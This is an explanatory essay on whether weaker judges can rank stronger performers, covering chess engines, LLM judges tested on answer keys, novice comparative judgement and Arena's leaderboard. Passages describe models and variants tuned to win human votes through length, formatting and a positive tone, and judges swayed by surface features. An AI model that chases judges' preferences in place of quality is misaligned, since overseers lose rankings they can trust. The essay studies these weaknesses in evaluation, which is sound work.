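Tests with stronger programs supported this. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko report that Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3 all ranked Capablanca above a control group of other champions, the control group above Euwe, and Euwe above Steinitz, at every search depth. They also repeated the full comparison with Rybka 3, then one of the strongest programs, and got broadly the same order. However, Rybka 3 put Garry Kasparov ahead of Anatoly Karpov, whereas Crafty had put Karpov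 ahead at every depth. Bobby Fischer also did much better with Rybka 3 than with Crafty.

The size of the losses depended on the program and its search depth, so it doesn't measure how well anyone played in absolute terms. One reader of the first study took Kasparov's score to mean that Crafty would gain a pawn on him every eight moves. Guid and Bratko replied that the scores measure only the average difference between a player's choices and the program's.

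### Strength or resemblance

The main objection comes from Søren Riis, a computer scientist and former competitive player, who argued that the method finds the champion who played most like Crafty. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, points out that Crafty itself would come first by this standard, ahead of programs that could easily beat it. He also gave examples of strong moves that Crafty undervalued. In a 2001 game against Nigel Short, Kasparov played a bishop move that Riis calls crushing. Crafty, searching 12 plies ahead, did not rank the move among its top 20 and counted it as an error of more than two pawns.

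Other readers objected that Crafty was weaker than the champions and might favor players of about its own strength. Guid and Bratko answered them with a small model, which Guid develops in his thesis. Suppose three players find the best move in 90%, 80% and 70% of positions, and the program finds it in 70%. Each position also has 10 inferior moves, and anyone who misses the best move picks one of these at random. The program credits a player whenever the two choose the same move. If p is the player's accuracy and m is the program's, the player gets credit in this share of positions:

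pm + (1 − p)(1 − m)/10

The three players get 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All three figures are too low, but the order is right, and the player who is only as good as the program gains no advantage from having similar skill. In this model, given enough positions, the order is right whenever the program finds the best move more than 1 time in 11, the rate expected from random choice.

In the model, the program's mistakes are independent of the players'. Suppose instead that whenever the 70% player and the program are both wrong about a position, they choose the same wrong move. The player's credit rises to 58%, which is above the 80% player's but below the 90% player's. If they are also wrong in exactly the same positions, the credit rises to 100%, as it does for a copy of a weak judge when that judge's answers are the answer key. A moderate overlap in style can therefore change the order of players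 close in ability without moving a player from one end of the list to the other.

The results from Rybka 3 are consistent with this. Capablanca and Steinitz kept their places in the ranking, while players with similar scores changed places. Guid and Bratko accept that a program's style may have a limited effect on the rankings. But agreement between programs can't rule out a shared bias. Chess programs of that period worked in broadly similar ways, and if they all undervalued long-term attacks, for example, they would all have scored the same attacking players too low.

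Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta raise similar concerns in *Chess Performance Benchmarking*. They say that the average loss measures how far a player's choices differ from the program's rather than how much the player errs, and that mistakes shared by the player and the program distort it. Because the order of the champions varied with search depth, they see no reason to treat the 12-ply ranking as definitive, though they accept that the players at the top and bottom seem well established.

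Riis also raised an objection that a stronger program wouldn't remove. In a position that is a draw with perfect play, all moves that keep the draw are objectively equal. The best practical choice is the one most likely to make the particular opponent go wrong, and no program's evaluation measures that directly.

### Easier positions

A player who steers toward simple positions, as Capablanca famously did, has fewer chances to make mistakes. To allow for this, the researchers estimated how hard each position was. Whenever a deeper search changed Crafty's first choice, they added the gap between its evaluations of the new first and second choices to the position's difficulty. They then estimated how each champion would have scored with the mix of difficulties Capablanca faced, or with the harder mix faced by Mikhail Tal, an attacking player.

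| Champion | Average loss in own games | With Capablanca's mix of difficulty | With Tal's mix of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.118 |
| Kramnik | 0.107 | 0.099 | 0.109 |
| Karpov | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Kasparov | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.133 |
| Tal | 0.146 | 0.140 | 0.149 |
| Euwe | 0.173 | 0.166 | 0.183 |
| Steinitz | 0.226 | 0.211 | 0.228 |

Kramnik moves ahead of Capablanca in both adjusted columns. Karpov is ahead of Kasparov on easier positions and slightly behind on harder ones. Steinitz remains last by a wide margin. Because Crafty also measured difficulty, the adjustment can't correct for anything Crafty failed to detect.

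The 1979 Montreal tournament shows how much the difficulty of positions can affect a ranking based on agreement with a chess engine. Karpov shared first place with Tal, scoring 12 points from 18 games. But when Regan and colleagues counted how often each player's move matched Rybka 3's first choice, Karpov came last of the ten players, at 49.9%. The average in their set of recent world championship games was 57.5%. A model that accounted for the available moves predicted only 51.1% for Karpov, so his low figure came mostly from unclear positions.

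The studies of champions can't show how accurate their rankings are, because nobody knows the true order of champions from different eras. Ratings from real games allow a check on the general approach. Haworth, Di Fatta and Regan grouped positions by the players' Elo ratings, from 2100 to 2700 in steps of 100. They estimated each group's competence from its moves alone, by finding the artificially weakened engine whose choices best matched those moves. The estimate rose at every step. This supports judging players by their moves, but each group supplied more than 12,000 positions, and the test doesn't show how weak the engine could have been and still produced this result.

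### Language models with a known answer key

Remeli and Hardt's questions had answer keys, so they could measure what the chess studies could not. Their main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. They used its comparisons to rank the candidates, and the last column below gives the share of candidate pairs ranked in the wrong order. A random ranking would get 50% of pairs wrong on average.

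| Question set | Candidates | Comparisons, approximately | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro, professional knowledge | 12 | 30,000 | 6% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 10 | 5,000 | 8.9% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 27 | 100,000 | 7.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | 13 | 115,000 | 7.7% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 11 | 10,000 | 20% |

On the first four sets, the judge was in the top half of the models, so those results provide little evidence about weak judges. SimpleQA is a better test because the judge's own accuracy there was 4.9%, while the best candidates reached about 50%. The judge's comparisons still put 44 of the 55 pairs of candidates in the right order (80%). When it instead marked single answers as right or wrong, its marks put only 34 pairs in the right order (61.8%).

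Part of this gap may come from how the two methods treated questions that models declined to answer. Some Claude models declined 36% to 62% of the questions. Remeli and Hardt removed these cases from the comparisons, but a judge marking single answers had to recognize them.

Other judges gave less tidy results on the same questions:

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Pairs in the wrong order, by comparison | Pairs in the wrong order, by marking |
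|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20–22% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |

Comparison beat marking for three of the four weak judges, but it didn't work well for all three. With phi-4, a small Microsoft model, comparison was only slightly better than chance. Marking was worse than chance because phi-4 marked 77% of refusals to answer as incorrect. The true ranking counted only attempted answers, so marking refusals as incorrect penalized cautious models that were often right when they did answer.

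The exception was Google's gemma-3-27b-it, which marked 91% of attempted answers as correct. It marked between 7.6% and 21.6% of answers as incorrect for the three least accurate candidates, but only 1.2% to 2.2% for the three most accurate. If it had made each kind of error at the same rate for every candidate, the weakest candidates' figures would have been below 5%. Its error rates therefore varied between candidates, in a way that helped the ranking. Remeli and Hardt attribute this to errors that happened to match the true order. A tester without the answer key couldn't have known that gemma's marks were better than its comparisons, or that the opposite was true of phi-4.

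With the strongest judge, o3, marking was better than comparison on SimpleQA. Averaged over all five question sets, the two methods performed about equally well with the gpt-oss models and o3 as judges. Comparison seems to fail less badly, which is a reason to use it when the judge's ability is unknown, but the evidence for this is limited to four weak judges on one question set.

### What the judge uses when correctness can't decide

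In about 58% of Remeli and Hardt's comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. Even then, the judge tended to prefer the more accurate model's answer. A ranking based only on these comparisons put 16% of pairs of candidate models in the wrong order on average, compared with 10% for a ranking based on all the comparisons.

The researchers traced part of this to "echo", their term for a model continuing past its final answer by repeating phrases or inventing new questions and answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, 65% of answers contained echo. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and less accurate models generally echoed more. In nearly half of the non-discriminative pairs, exactly one of the two answers contained echo.

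To test whether echo itself changed the verdicts, the researchers added it to pairs that had none by appending the question and answer three more times. The judge, o3, originally chose answer A in 65% of 500 pairs. Adding echo to A lowered this to 29%, and adding it to B raised it to 81%. Among 108 discriminative pairs, the difference between adding echo to A and adding it to B was only 7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

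So o3 relied on correctness when it could judge it, and otherwise on tidiness. Tidiness helped because the less accurate models in this group were less tidy. It would not help rank strong models that all stop where they should, and a developer could remove echo without making a model more accurate. The experiment also used a strong judge on reasoning questions, so it doesn't explain how gpt-oss-20b ranked models on SimpleQA.

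Discriminative pairs gave the clearest signal where there were enough of them. Using only these pairs cut the share ranked in the wrong order from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. However, a tester needs the answer key to identify these pairs. Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for models from its own developer made little difference to the rankings.

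### Why the weak judge didn't reverse the order

These results are compatible with the proof that a weaker judge can exactly reverse a ranking. That proof requires every wrong answer from a candidate to match a wrong answer from the judge, which is plausible for yes-or-no questions. On SimpleQA, which asks for things like names and dates, two models that don't know the answer will often give different wrong answers. A judge that would have named the wrong person can also find the right name more plausible when comparing it with another.

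The judge doesn't need much of this ability. Suppose it picks the correct answer in 60% of pairs where only one answer is correct, and has no preference in the others. A candidate with 50% accuracy then wins 54% of its comparisons against one with 10%. Each SimpleQA candidate took part in about 1,800 comparisons, so the margin of error for its win rate is a little over 2 percentage points, which is small enough to separate candidates this far apart. If their accuracies differed by only 2 points, the better one would win 50.2% of comparisons, and a tester would need about 490,000 comparisons between them to detect the difference reliably. A tiny preference for one candidate's style would outweigh that 0.2-point advantage.

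The size of the accuracy gaps between candidates therefore matters a great deal. Remeli and Hardt's lists included very small models as well as leading ones, and whenever two models were within one percentage point in accuracy, they removed one. To test the effect of this filter, they restored the near-ties on GSM8K, which raised the number of candidates from 27 to 41. The share of pairs in the wrong order rose only from 7.4% to about 9%. But they ran this test only on school mathematics, where the judge was competent, and not on SimpleQA, where near-ties should cause the most errors.

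The share of pairs in the wrong order also counts mistakes at the bottom of the list as much as mistakes at the top, so a low share doesn't guarantee that the judge found the best model. Remeli and Hardt did not test candidates trained to win comparisons, and they could not test open-ended tasks because those have no answer key to check the ranking against.

### Novices judging mathematics

Schools and universities also use paired comparisons, usually called "comparative judgement". In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria* (2014), Jones and Alcock reported an experiment with judges who could not have answered the question themselves. In the experiment, 168 first-year mathematics students had each written a page about the limits, continuity and partial derivatives of an unusual function. Judges saw two pages at a time and chose the one that showed better conceptual understanding.

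Three kinds of judge ranked the same pages: mathematics lecturers and postgraduates, the students themselves, and nine social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus. The researchers then correlated the resulting scores. The last column converts the correlations into shares of pairs, assuming the scores are roughly normally distributed, to make them easier to compare with the results for language models.

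| Comparison | Correlation | Pairs in opposite order, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| One group of experts with another | 0.86 | 17% |
| Students with experts | 0.77 | 22% |
| One group of students with another | 0.72 | 24% |
| Novices with experts | 0.64 | 28% |
| File size of the scanned page with experts | 0.45 | 35% |

The novices did much better than chance, and better than Jones and Alcock had expected. One reason may be that both novices and experts favored longer answers. File size, a crude measure of how much a student wrote, had a correlation of 0.45 with each group's ranking. Length can't be the whole explanation, because a rough calculation that removes its effect still leaves a correlation of about 0.55 between novices and experts. In interviews, however, the novices explained their choices only by presentation, such as clear diagrams and a sensible order, while the experts also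 mentioned whether the mathematics was right.

Neat presentation, like echo, is a surface feature that happened to correlate with quality among these candidates. If every student had learned to write long, well-organized answers, the novices would have had much less basis for ranking them.

The novices' judgments were also the most consistent, so a tester who had only the consistency figures would have trusted them most. On a standard measure of internal consistency, where 1 is perfect, the novices scored 0.97, the two expert groups 0.93 and 0.89, and the two student groups 0.86 and 0.73.

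According to a post from Loughborough University, critics of comparative judgement worry that non-experts sometimes produce rankings that correlate with those of experts. Novices may be able to recognize good work, or neatness may sway experts as well as novices, and the correlation alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the students worried about shared mistakes. One complained that at least half of the answers they had read wrongly described the function as continuous everywhere, so the students who wrote them would probably reject a correct answer. Shared mistakes like this can lead weak judges to reverse a ranking, but the students' verdicts still agreed fairly well with the experts', perhaps because the answers differed in many other ways. The students were less reliable when judging their own work. The software accidentally showed students their own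 page in 29 comparisons, and they chose it every time. Jones and Alcock removed these verdicts before the analysis.

In *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement*, Jones and Wheadon tested the effect of comparison itself by randomly assigning 157 pupils aged 13 to 15 either to compare pairs of answers about fractions or to rate answers one at a time from 0 to 100. Agreement with experts was acceptable for comparison but poor for rating. But the pupils had the correct order of the fractions on a strip of paper and could talk to their neighbors. The answers also came from pupils of about the same age, so the experiment is better evidence about comparison than about judging stronger performers.

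Single marks can also correlate well with teachers' marks. Jones and Wheadon cite an earlier review in which students' overall marks, given without criteria, had an average correlation of 0.72 with teachers' marks across 17 studies. The average correlation was 0.53 when students marked criterion by criterion. Van Meenen found only a small correlation with teachers' marks when 260 students used criteria to mark one another's essays about air pollutants.

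Novices did less well when the subject was mathematical proof. In a 2021 study by Davies and others, mathematicians and educated non-mathematicians compared written explanations of what a proof is, and the two groups' scores correlated only modestly. This suggests that the mathematicians were judging the mathematics rather than the grammar or the quality of the writing, as an examiner would want. It also suggests that outsiders may miss the qualities that matter most when they rank experts.

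## Where judges stop seeing differences at the top

If weaker judges can't tell strong candidates apart, ratings based on their verdicts should bunch together at the top while other measures keep rising. This has happened on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), which has collected millions of people's verdicts on AI models. But weak judges are only one possible explanation, and the votes alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

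### How Arena collects votes

On Arena, a visitor enters any prompt they choose, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one answer or calls a tie, and only then sees which models wrote them. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. Nobody checks the answers against an answer key.

In May 2026 Arena added a second source of votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena now turns 10% of single-model chat sessions into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. These comparisons tend to involve longer and harder prompts, and they revealed two new biases. The answer on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the same company as the one the visitor had been chatting with. Arena can estimate both effects as part of the fit and correct for them because it assigns models and their positions at random, so neither effect depends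 on how good a model is.

### Similar scores for different models

On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 text models using 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was fifteenth with 1,493. With that 34-point lead, Gemini 4 Carbon is expected to win 55% of comparisons between the two. It is expected to win 78% against Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model with 1,305 points.

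The fifteen entries at the top may have similar ratings because they are about equally good. All of them come from Google, Meta and Anthropic, and some are versions of the same model. The narrow range therefore doesn't prove that voters are missing differences. A better test is whether models that differ by some other measure also differ in the votes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a suitable comparison because Arena's votes don't affect it. The index excludes Elo-style ratings, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

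| Model | Arena score | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,458 | 149.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 | 155.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 | 156.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | below 1,493 | 158.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 | 161.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,502 | 166 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 166 |

The two values of 166 come from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and the others are from a few months earlier. Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, so the values shift slightly and a difference of a point or two means little. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had put Fable 5.1 at 164.

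Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1 are about ten points apart on Epoch AI's index. Epoch finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so ten points is more than eight months of progress. When Epoch launched the index, five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete. Yet Arena's voters rate these two models almost the same. They also give Fable 5.2 a score of 1,502. That model came out in November, nine months after Opus 4.6, and Hong describes it as one of the two models at the top of Epoch's index.

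A shortage of votes can't explain this. With 10,000 votes, a model's score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so Arena couldn't detect a one-point lead but would have detected a large one.

Opus 4.6 scores 45 Arena points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about six points higher on the index, but Anthropic's models gain no more Arena points over the next ten index points. A ceiling in the judges' ability would produce this pattern. However, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also come from different companies, and differences between companies are large on Arena. For example, Gemini 4 Argon is 18 Arena points ahead of Fable 5.1 with the same index value.

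The two rankings disagree more about OpenAI's models. In November 2026, Arena ranked a March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o 101st, ahead of GPT-5.2 (108th), GPT-5 (113th) and o3 (119th). Those three are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI scores them at 153.8, 150.0 and 147.1, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 129.3. The March version was probably better than the November one, but at 14 points a year, four months of progress would add about 5 points, and matching the reasoning models would take 18 or more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index in October, and Arena had added it to the text ranking in September, but no OpenAI model was in Arena's top fifteen.

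The index can be wrong too. Epoch AI warns that developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which inflates the results. This could account for some of the disagreement, but the inflation would have to be very large for GPT-5 to be no better than GPT-4o.

### Weak judges, easy prompts or taste

Voters might be unable to tell which answer is better. They might also be perfectly able to, but ask questions that every leading model answers well. These two explanations can produce the same ratings. Suppose candidate A is better than candidate B, and the judge tosses a coin unless exactly one answer is correct:

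| Prompts | A answers correctly | B answers correctly | Judge's accuracy when one answer is correct | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 97% | 100% | 7 points |
| Hard | 80% | 50% | 53% | 6 points |
| Hard | 80% | 50% | 100% | 108 points |

A tester who sees a lead of 6 or 7 points can't tell whether the judge is perfect and the prompts are easy, or the judge is almost guessing and the prompts are hard. Harder prompts would help in the first case but would do very little in the second.

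Mowshowitz's experience fits the easy-prompt explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the model not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but well worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks. Someone who notices the difference on hard tasks could still vote for either model on an ordinary question. This is one person's opinion, but it is consistent with Arena's similar scores for the two models, 1,502 and 1,507.

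Neither explanation accounts for ChatGPT-4o's position, because random mistakes and easy prompts shrink the gap between two models but don't reverse it. The most likely reason is taste. Visitors may like ChatGPT-4o's manner, or prefer a quick conversational answer to a careful one. Arena publishes ranks but not scores for these OpenAI models, so ChatGPT-4o's lead over GPT-5 may be too small to matter. But even a tie would be surprising if votes mainly reflected the abilities the index measures.

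Judges aren't necessarily wrong to prefer the more pleasant of two correct answers. Arena presents the list as an answer to which model is "best at everyday chat", and the more pleasant answer is better for that purpose. But it would be a mistake to read the same list as a ranking of which models can solve the hardest problems.

Averaging over different kinds of work can also shrink the gaps in a ranking, even with perfect judges. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. If half of the voters asked about mathematics and half about programming, the two models' leads would partly cancel, and the overall scores would not show how far each model led in its stronger field.

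### Expert users and harder prompts

In November 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, launched a ranking that uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares this ranking with the general one for 139 models, using data from December 1, 2025.

On general prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 had 1,460 points and xAI's Grok 4.1 had 1,465, so each would win about half of their comparisons with each other. On expert prompts, Opus 4.5 had 1,545 and Grok 4.1 had 1,440, so Opus 4.5 would be expected to win 65%.

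This pair is an extreme case, because no other model gained as much with experts as Opus 4.5 did. Among many pairs that tie on one measure, some will differ widely on another by chance alone. Patterns across groups of models are better evidence. The 42 reasoning models gained a median of 15 points with experts, while the other 97 lost a median of 9. The gap was largest at Google, where reasoning models gained 16 points on average and the others lost 29.

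ChatGPT-4o lost 18 points on expert prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 generations gained 14 to 35, a relative shift of 32 to 53 points. A newer model previously tied with ChatGPT-4o would now win 55% to 58% of their comparisons. Votes can therefore reflect the advantage of reasoning models, at least with these prompts and voters.

The person who writes a prompt on Arena also judges the answers, so an expert ranking has both harder questions and better-informed judges. To separate these effects, Arena could compare the same experts' votes on their easy and hard prompts. It could also show the experts' prompts and the models' answers to ordinary visitors. If the visitors' votes separated the models as widely as the experts' did, difficulty would be the main cause. If their votes were close to 50–50, the experts' knowledge would matter more.

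Experts may also have their own tastes. Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without reasoning and only 52 with it, although extra reasoning should help most on hard questions. The 105-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 is also much wider than benchmark results suggest. Epoch AI scores Opus 4.5 at 149.6, and the Grok models on either side of 4.1 at 147.1 (Grok 4) and 148.9 (Grok 4.3 Beta). The experts may have noticed something that benchmarks don't measure, or they may simply have preferred Opus 4.5's writing style.

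Arena has since started to rely less on votes. Agent Arena, a ranking it launched in June 2026, follows models through longer tasks and counts signs of success or trouble, such as whether the user downloads the file, objects or has to try again. These signs require less judgment from the user, but they can have a ceiling too. One score originally measured how well a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model earned no credit for getting everything right the first time and had more chances to pass if it made more mistakes. In September Arena changed the score to count every turn it could assess, because the newest models needed fewer corrections and the old score didn't reflect this.

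### Model judges and known answers

Arena's prompts have no answer key, so nobody can measure how often its voters choose the correct answer. Researchers can measure this for AI judges by testing them on questions with known answers.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used hard questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming to build pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. Both answers in each pair came from the same model, so the judge couldn't choose by recognizing one model's style. GPT-4o was right on about 57% of the pairs built from its own answers. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, was right on about 75%, and o3-mini reached about 81% in early 2025.

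Today's leading models are probably more accurate on those pairs, because the questions are now much easier for them. But a ranking depends on how accurately a judge compares answers from candidates at least as strong as itself, and pairs written by GPT-4o can't test that for a model from 2026. Testers would have to build new pairs from the newest models' answers to questions they still sometimes get wrong.

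In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how well a fixed judge performs as the models it judges improve. They trained three small open models to judge pairs of answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. The answers came either from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems or from newer ones that solved 42% to 50%. Both groups were tested on the same problems, and as in *JudgeBench*, each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. Judges saw every pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

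The table shows the results for judges trained both to imitate correct verdicts and to prefer them to incorrect ones.

| Judge | Trained on older answers, tested on older answers | Trained on older answers, tested on newer answers | Trained on newer answers, tested on newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

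Singh and colleagues tried three training methods on each of the three judges, and all nine combinations became less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The drop was smaller on MMLU Pro, the test of professional knowledge, at most 1.8 points.

A drop of this size would flatten a ranking slightly, but not nearly enough to turn a large difference into a tie. When Mistral-24B's score falls from 71.4% to 65.2%, the measured gaps between candidates shrink by 9% to 29%. The shrinkage is 9% if the judge fails because it changes its pick when the order changes, and 29% if it picks the wrong answer both times.

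The drop also comes partly from the judges' lack of experience with newer answers. The judges were 3 to 5 points less accurate on newer answers even before any training, but after training on newer answers, they were more accurate on those than on older ones. So the stronger models' answers weren't beyond these judges. However, the researchers used an answer key to create the training examples, and no such key exists for retraining a judge when candidates do work that nobody can check.

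The results are also hard to apply to a ranking like Arena's. "Newer" here means newer than the answers in the training data, and some of those answers came from models released before the judge. The judges never compared answers from two different models, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would rank older and newer models in the wrong order.

New questions reduced judges' accuracy more than new models did. The version of Mistral-24B trained on newer answers scored 81.3% on fresh answers to questions from its training, but 71.1% on questions it had never seen. Accuracy on familiar questions can therefore overstate how well a judge will do on the new, harder questions that testers need for stronger candidates.

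### Grading real work by hand

Epoch AI's staff have tested models on their own work, where they know what a good result looks like. In the first round, in October 2026, they gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the staff judged the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with an average of 65%.

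Those two models also score about the same on Epoch's index, so the graders' results match the benchmarks here. Arena ranks Fable 5.1 ninth and GPT-6 Astra outside the top fifteen, although the difference in points may be small.

An average score of 65% leaves plenty of room above the best models, so these tasks are hard enough to distinguish them. But with only 11 tasks, one or two bad results could change the ranking, and Epoch's work may suit one model better than another.

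A larger set of difficult tasks did produce a winner. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from specialists in fields such as chip design, law, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. They also call Gemini 4 Neon, which is third on Arena, overrated. Hard tasks can therefore rank the leading models, but the order depends on the mix of fields, and GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have ranked lower on a test of software engineering alone.

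Epoch's graders also had the advantage of being able to do the tasks themselves, which judges of superhuman work won't have. Hong reported that even the two models at the top of Epoch's index in November fell short of the standard for employees, so the results don't show how well the graders would rank models more capable than themselves.

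## Winning votes without being better

A developer can raise a chatbot's rating on Arena by making the model more capable or by making its answers more appealing to voters. The rating alone can't show which happened. In most of the experiments so far, nobody had tailored the answers to the judge, but commercial developers can study the votes, then choose or train their models to win more of them.

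### Style as an extra term in the fit

Some of what appeals to voters is easy to count. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that first ran Arena asked why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. It added four features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry fit: their length and their numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. If s is a model's strength and z is the difference between two answers in one feature, the fit becomes

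log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, then rescaled. Before rescaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (pieces of words) differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The computer estimates the γs and the strengths together. A model's strength then describes how the model would do against opponents whose answers had the same length and formatting as its own.

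The table converts the published γs into rating points, taking the rescaled unit to be one standard deviation.

| Feature | Advantage with all four features in the fit | Advantage with formatting only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 43 points | left out |
| Lists | 5 points | 19 points |
| Headers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Bold phrases | 3 points | 10 points |

Length matters most. Between two equally strong models, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation would win about 56% of the time. When length is left out of the fit, the estimated effects of formatting grow, presumably because long answers also tend to have more lists and bold text. Each feature's estimated effect includes part of the effect of any related feature that is left out.

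When every answer had its own quality score, finished answers alone were not enough to separate style from quality. Arena's fit avoids this problem by giving each model one strength for all its answers, so it can compare votes for a model's long answers with votes for its short ones. But this assumes that a model's long answers are no better than its short ones, apart from their style. That is probably false in a case LMSYS gives, where an answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and may also be more accurate. The style correction would then take away credit the model had earned.

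The correction, which Arena calls style control, moved several models a long way:

| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

How far a model moves in the ranking depends on which features the fit includes. With the same votes, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when the fit included only length, to 8th when it included only formatting, and to 10th when it included both.

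Style control also can't correct for a feature that nobody has measured. In 2025 Arena added controls for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which a Google model sorted into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers had won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones, the equivalent of a 100-point lead. After this change, xAI's Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

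Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes that also corrects for how long an answer takes to load. The same correction doesn't suit every kind of task. In August 2025, Arena stopped using style control by default in its ranking of models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

Confident false statements are harder to count than emojis. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. AI judges can have the same weakness. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges' preferences didn't correlate with concrete measures of world knowledge or safety. Remeli and Hardt's judges did better, but their task was to pick the correct answer to questions that had one. In July 2026 Arena launched a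 ranking based on factual accuracy as well as votes. Someone or something has to check the facts, so when the checker can't verify them, the ranking only moves the problem from the voters to the checker.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the 27 variants

In April 2025 Arena criticized Meta for not making clear that the Llama 4 Maverick model on its list was "a customized model to optimize for human preference," according to Willison (2025). In its announcement, which Willison also quotes, Meta had reported a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version." The version that people could download was different. After Arena added that version to the list, it ranked 32nd by April 12, The Decoder (2025) reported, though score differences between models were often small.

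The episode shows how much a model's rating can depend on which version the voters see. Finding out whether the two versions also differed in ability would require giving both the same tests with known answers. Voters may even have underrated the released version. Meta said that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks, but in November 2026 Arena ranked the released version 260th, below both.

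Meta had also tried many other variants. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private Meta models competing under other names before Llama 4's release. Google had 10. Including Arena's separate ranking for images brought Meta's total to 43. A company could see the private scores and publish only its favorite variant, and the public never saw the scores of the rest.

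Choosing the highest score raises a rating even if all the variants are equally good. Every score contains some luck, and the variant with the highest score has usually had better luck than the others. A single score has a 2.3% chance of landing more than two standard errors above the true value, but with 27 scores there is a 46% chance that at least one will. On average, the best of 27 equal variants scores almost exactly two standard errors above their common true value.

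In rating points, the effect depends on the number of votes. The table assumes evenly matched opponents with known ratings, and no ties.

| Equal variants tested | Expected excess of the best, 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

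Singh, Nan and colleagues, several of whom worked for the AI company Cohere, tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

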